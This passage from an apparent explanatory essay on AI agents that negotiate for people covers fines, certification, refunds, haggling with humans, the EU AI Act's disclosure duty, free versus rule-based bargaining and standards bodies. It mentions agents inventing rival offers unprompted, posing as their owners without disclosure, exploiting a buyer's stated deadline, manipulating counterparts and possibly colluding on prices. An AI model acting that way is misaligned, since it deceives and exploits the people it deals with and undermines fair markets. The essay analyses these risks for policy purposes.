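As with phantom letters, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of discovery. If an invented rival offer is worth $20 and auditors check one conversation in 50, the penalty must be more than $1,000. That would be a harsh fine for a consumer whose agent made up the offer without being told to. It makes more sense to fine the principal for what they told the model to do, and the provider for what the model does unprompted, since every copy may do the same.

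Testing agents in advance could reduce the need for fines. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, Anthropic's researchers compared their agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price, and with brokers and advisers who must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their client.

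Recourse has to be cheap enough for the size of the deal, since nobody will go to arbitration over a $40 keyboard. The draft of the Legal Context Protocol lists escrow, reputation systems and returns procedures as alternatives. For small purchases, an automatic refund is probably worth more than a right to sue. There have also been attempts to automate dispute resolution, including an IETF Internet-Draft (2025), due to expire in April 2026, that set out a machine-readable procedure for conflicts between agents. None of this would have helped the man outside Robb's building, because he hadn't agreed to any protocol and had lost an evening rather than money.

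### When the other side is a person

The theory's strongest results depend on both sides playing the recommended strategy, but people don't do this. Albayaydh and Zhao give the example of the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the second person refuses, both get nothing. In theory the second person should accept any amount, but in experiments people often reject small ones. An agent that pushed a person as far as equilibrium analysis suggests might therefore lose deals that a less demanding agent would make.

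An agent can also keep haggling long after a person tires. Suppose each extra round reduces the value of a deal by a tenth for the person and by only a hundredth for the agent's owner. In Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, the person then gets only about 8 or 9 percent of the gain. Limiting the number of rounds would not be enough, because an agent that made the last offer could take almost everything. It would be fairer to keep every offer open for a day, so that the person isn't penalized for thinking about it, and to let the person make the last offer or buy at the posted price.

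The buyer of the keyboard thought he was talking to Robb the whole time. Muse's messages came from Robb's account, and nothing marked them as automated. People might use different bargaining tactics, or give different information, if they knew they were dealing with a machine. A buyer who thinks the seller is human might mention needing the keyboard by Monday without realizing that a machine will use this in every later message.

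Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are clearly told, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, and a company that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty doesn't apply if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI, but a message from a stranger's ordinary account wouldn't seem to qualify for this exception.

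The duty falls on the company that provides the system, so a user in Robb's position wouldn't have to remember to add a warning. The duty didn't protect the buyer in Toronto, but Dots have just become available in Europe, where they send emails for their users. It is hard to argue that a personal assistant is "intended" to interact only with its owner when its maker advertises that it will negotiate with other people.

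A person who is told they are dealing with an agent still doesn't know whether it can bind its principal, whether it is allowed to bluff or how to reach a human. A committee could require the agent's first message to include these facts. The platform's operator is in the best position to label an agent's messages, since it knows which ones they are. Robb had expected a label because Meta owns the marketplace, the messaging service and Muse.

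### The case for free bargaining

Fixed rules can prevent good deals. Suppose the hotel is nearly empty on Thursdays and would accept $760 for a stay that begins a day earlier. The earlier start would be worth $40 less to the buyer, lowering its ceiling to $960. The two sides could share a gain of $200 instead of $90. Two agents that talk freely might discover this quickly. The arbiter would never find it, because it takes the request as given, and Cognizant says any change in the requirements needs a new deal.

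The experiments give some support to this view. Agents that could say what they liked nearly always reached agreement, and in Liang and Xu's bargaining they missed little of the possible gain, apart from what they lost to delay. Rules are also hard to adopt and hard to change. If a committee fixes a price formula for millions of agents and the formula favors experienced sellers, everyone has to keep using it until the companies agree on another.

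Free bargaining looks much worse when one side has a weaker model or no agent at all. It also gives agents the most opportunity to manipulate the other side. Probably the strongest argument for fixed rules is that anyone can check whether a published formula gave the right price, while a consumer can't tell afterwards whether a negotiation was fair, just as the participants in Project Deal couldn't.

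The two approaches can work together. The agents could talk freely to find out which dates, rooms and cancellation terms are worth considering, and then submit each serious option to a fixed rule that sets the price. An agent may still reveal its principal's price ceiling during the conversation. The combination would work best if the agent didn't know the ceiling, although the agent would then find it harder to tell which options are worth pursuing.

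Competition could suffer under either approach. Clubic reports that the French competition authority relayed several companies' fears that algorithmic collusion could follow if agents come to negotiate prices with each other. Sellers' agents that talk freely might learn to avoid undercutting each other. With a shared arbiter, agents wouldn't need to talk privately to set prices, but the arbiter's operator would know the lowest price each hotel would accept.

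### Who sets the rules?

The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees both MCP and A2A, is something like Zlotkin and Rosenschein's committee for the technical standards. The founding contributors to the Legal Context Protocol include Google, IBM, the payments company Circle and the retailer Wayfair, and The Paypers reports that the protocol's governance should move to a neutral foundation over time. The American Arbitration Association, which helped launch the protocol, earns its income from resolving disputes, so it has a financial interest in contracts that require arbitration.

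No committee yet sets rules for how agents bargain. Clubic observes that, until there is a law, the companies that build the agents write the rules. Meta decided how Muse would treat a pickup address, and Anthropic is deciding how hard its agents should bargain. The French authority wants open standards for agents' purchases, so that no dominant company can dictate the rules.

Open standards would help rival companies more than people without agents, like the man who came for the keyboard. No one on an engineers' committee would have represented him. Consumer organizations could join the committee, and regulators could require companies to test their rules on people who have no agent. One reasonable test is whether those people do at least as well as they would have done at an ordinary posted price. The committee would have to use prices from before the agents arrived, because a hotel that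 expects to haggle can raise its list price first.
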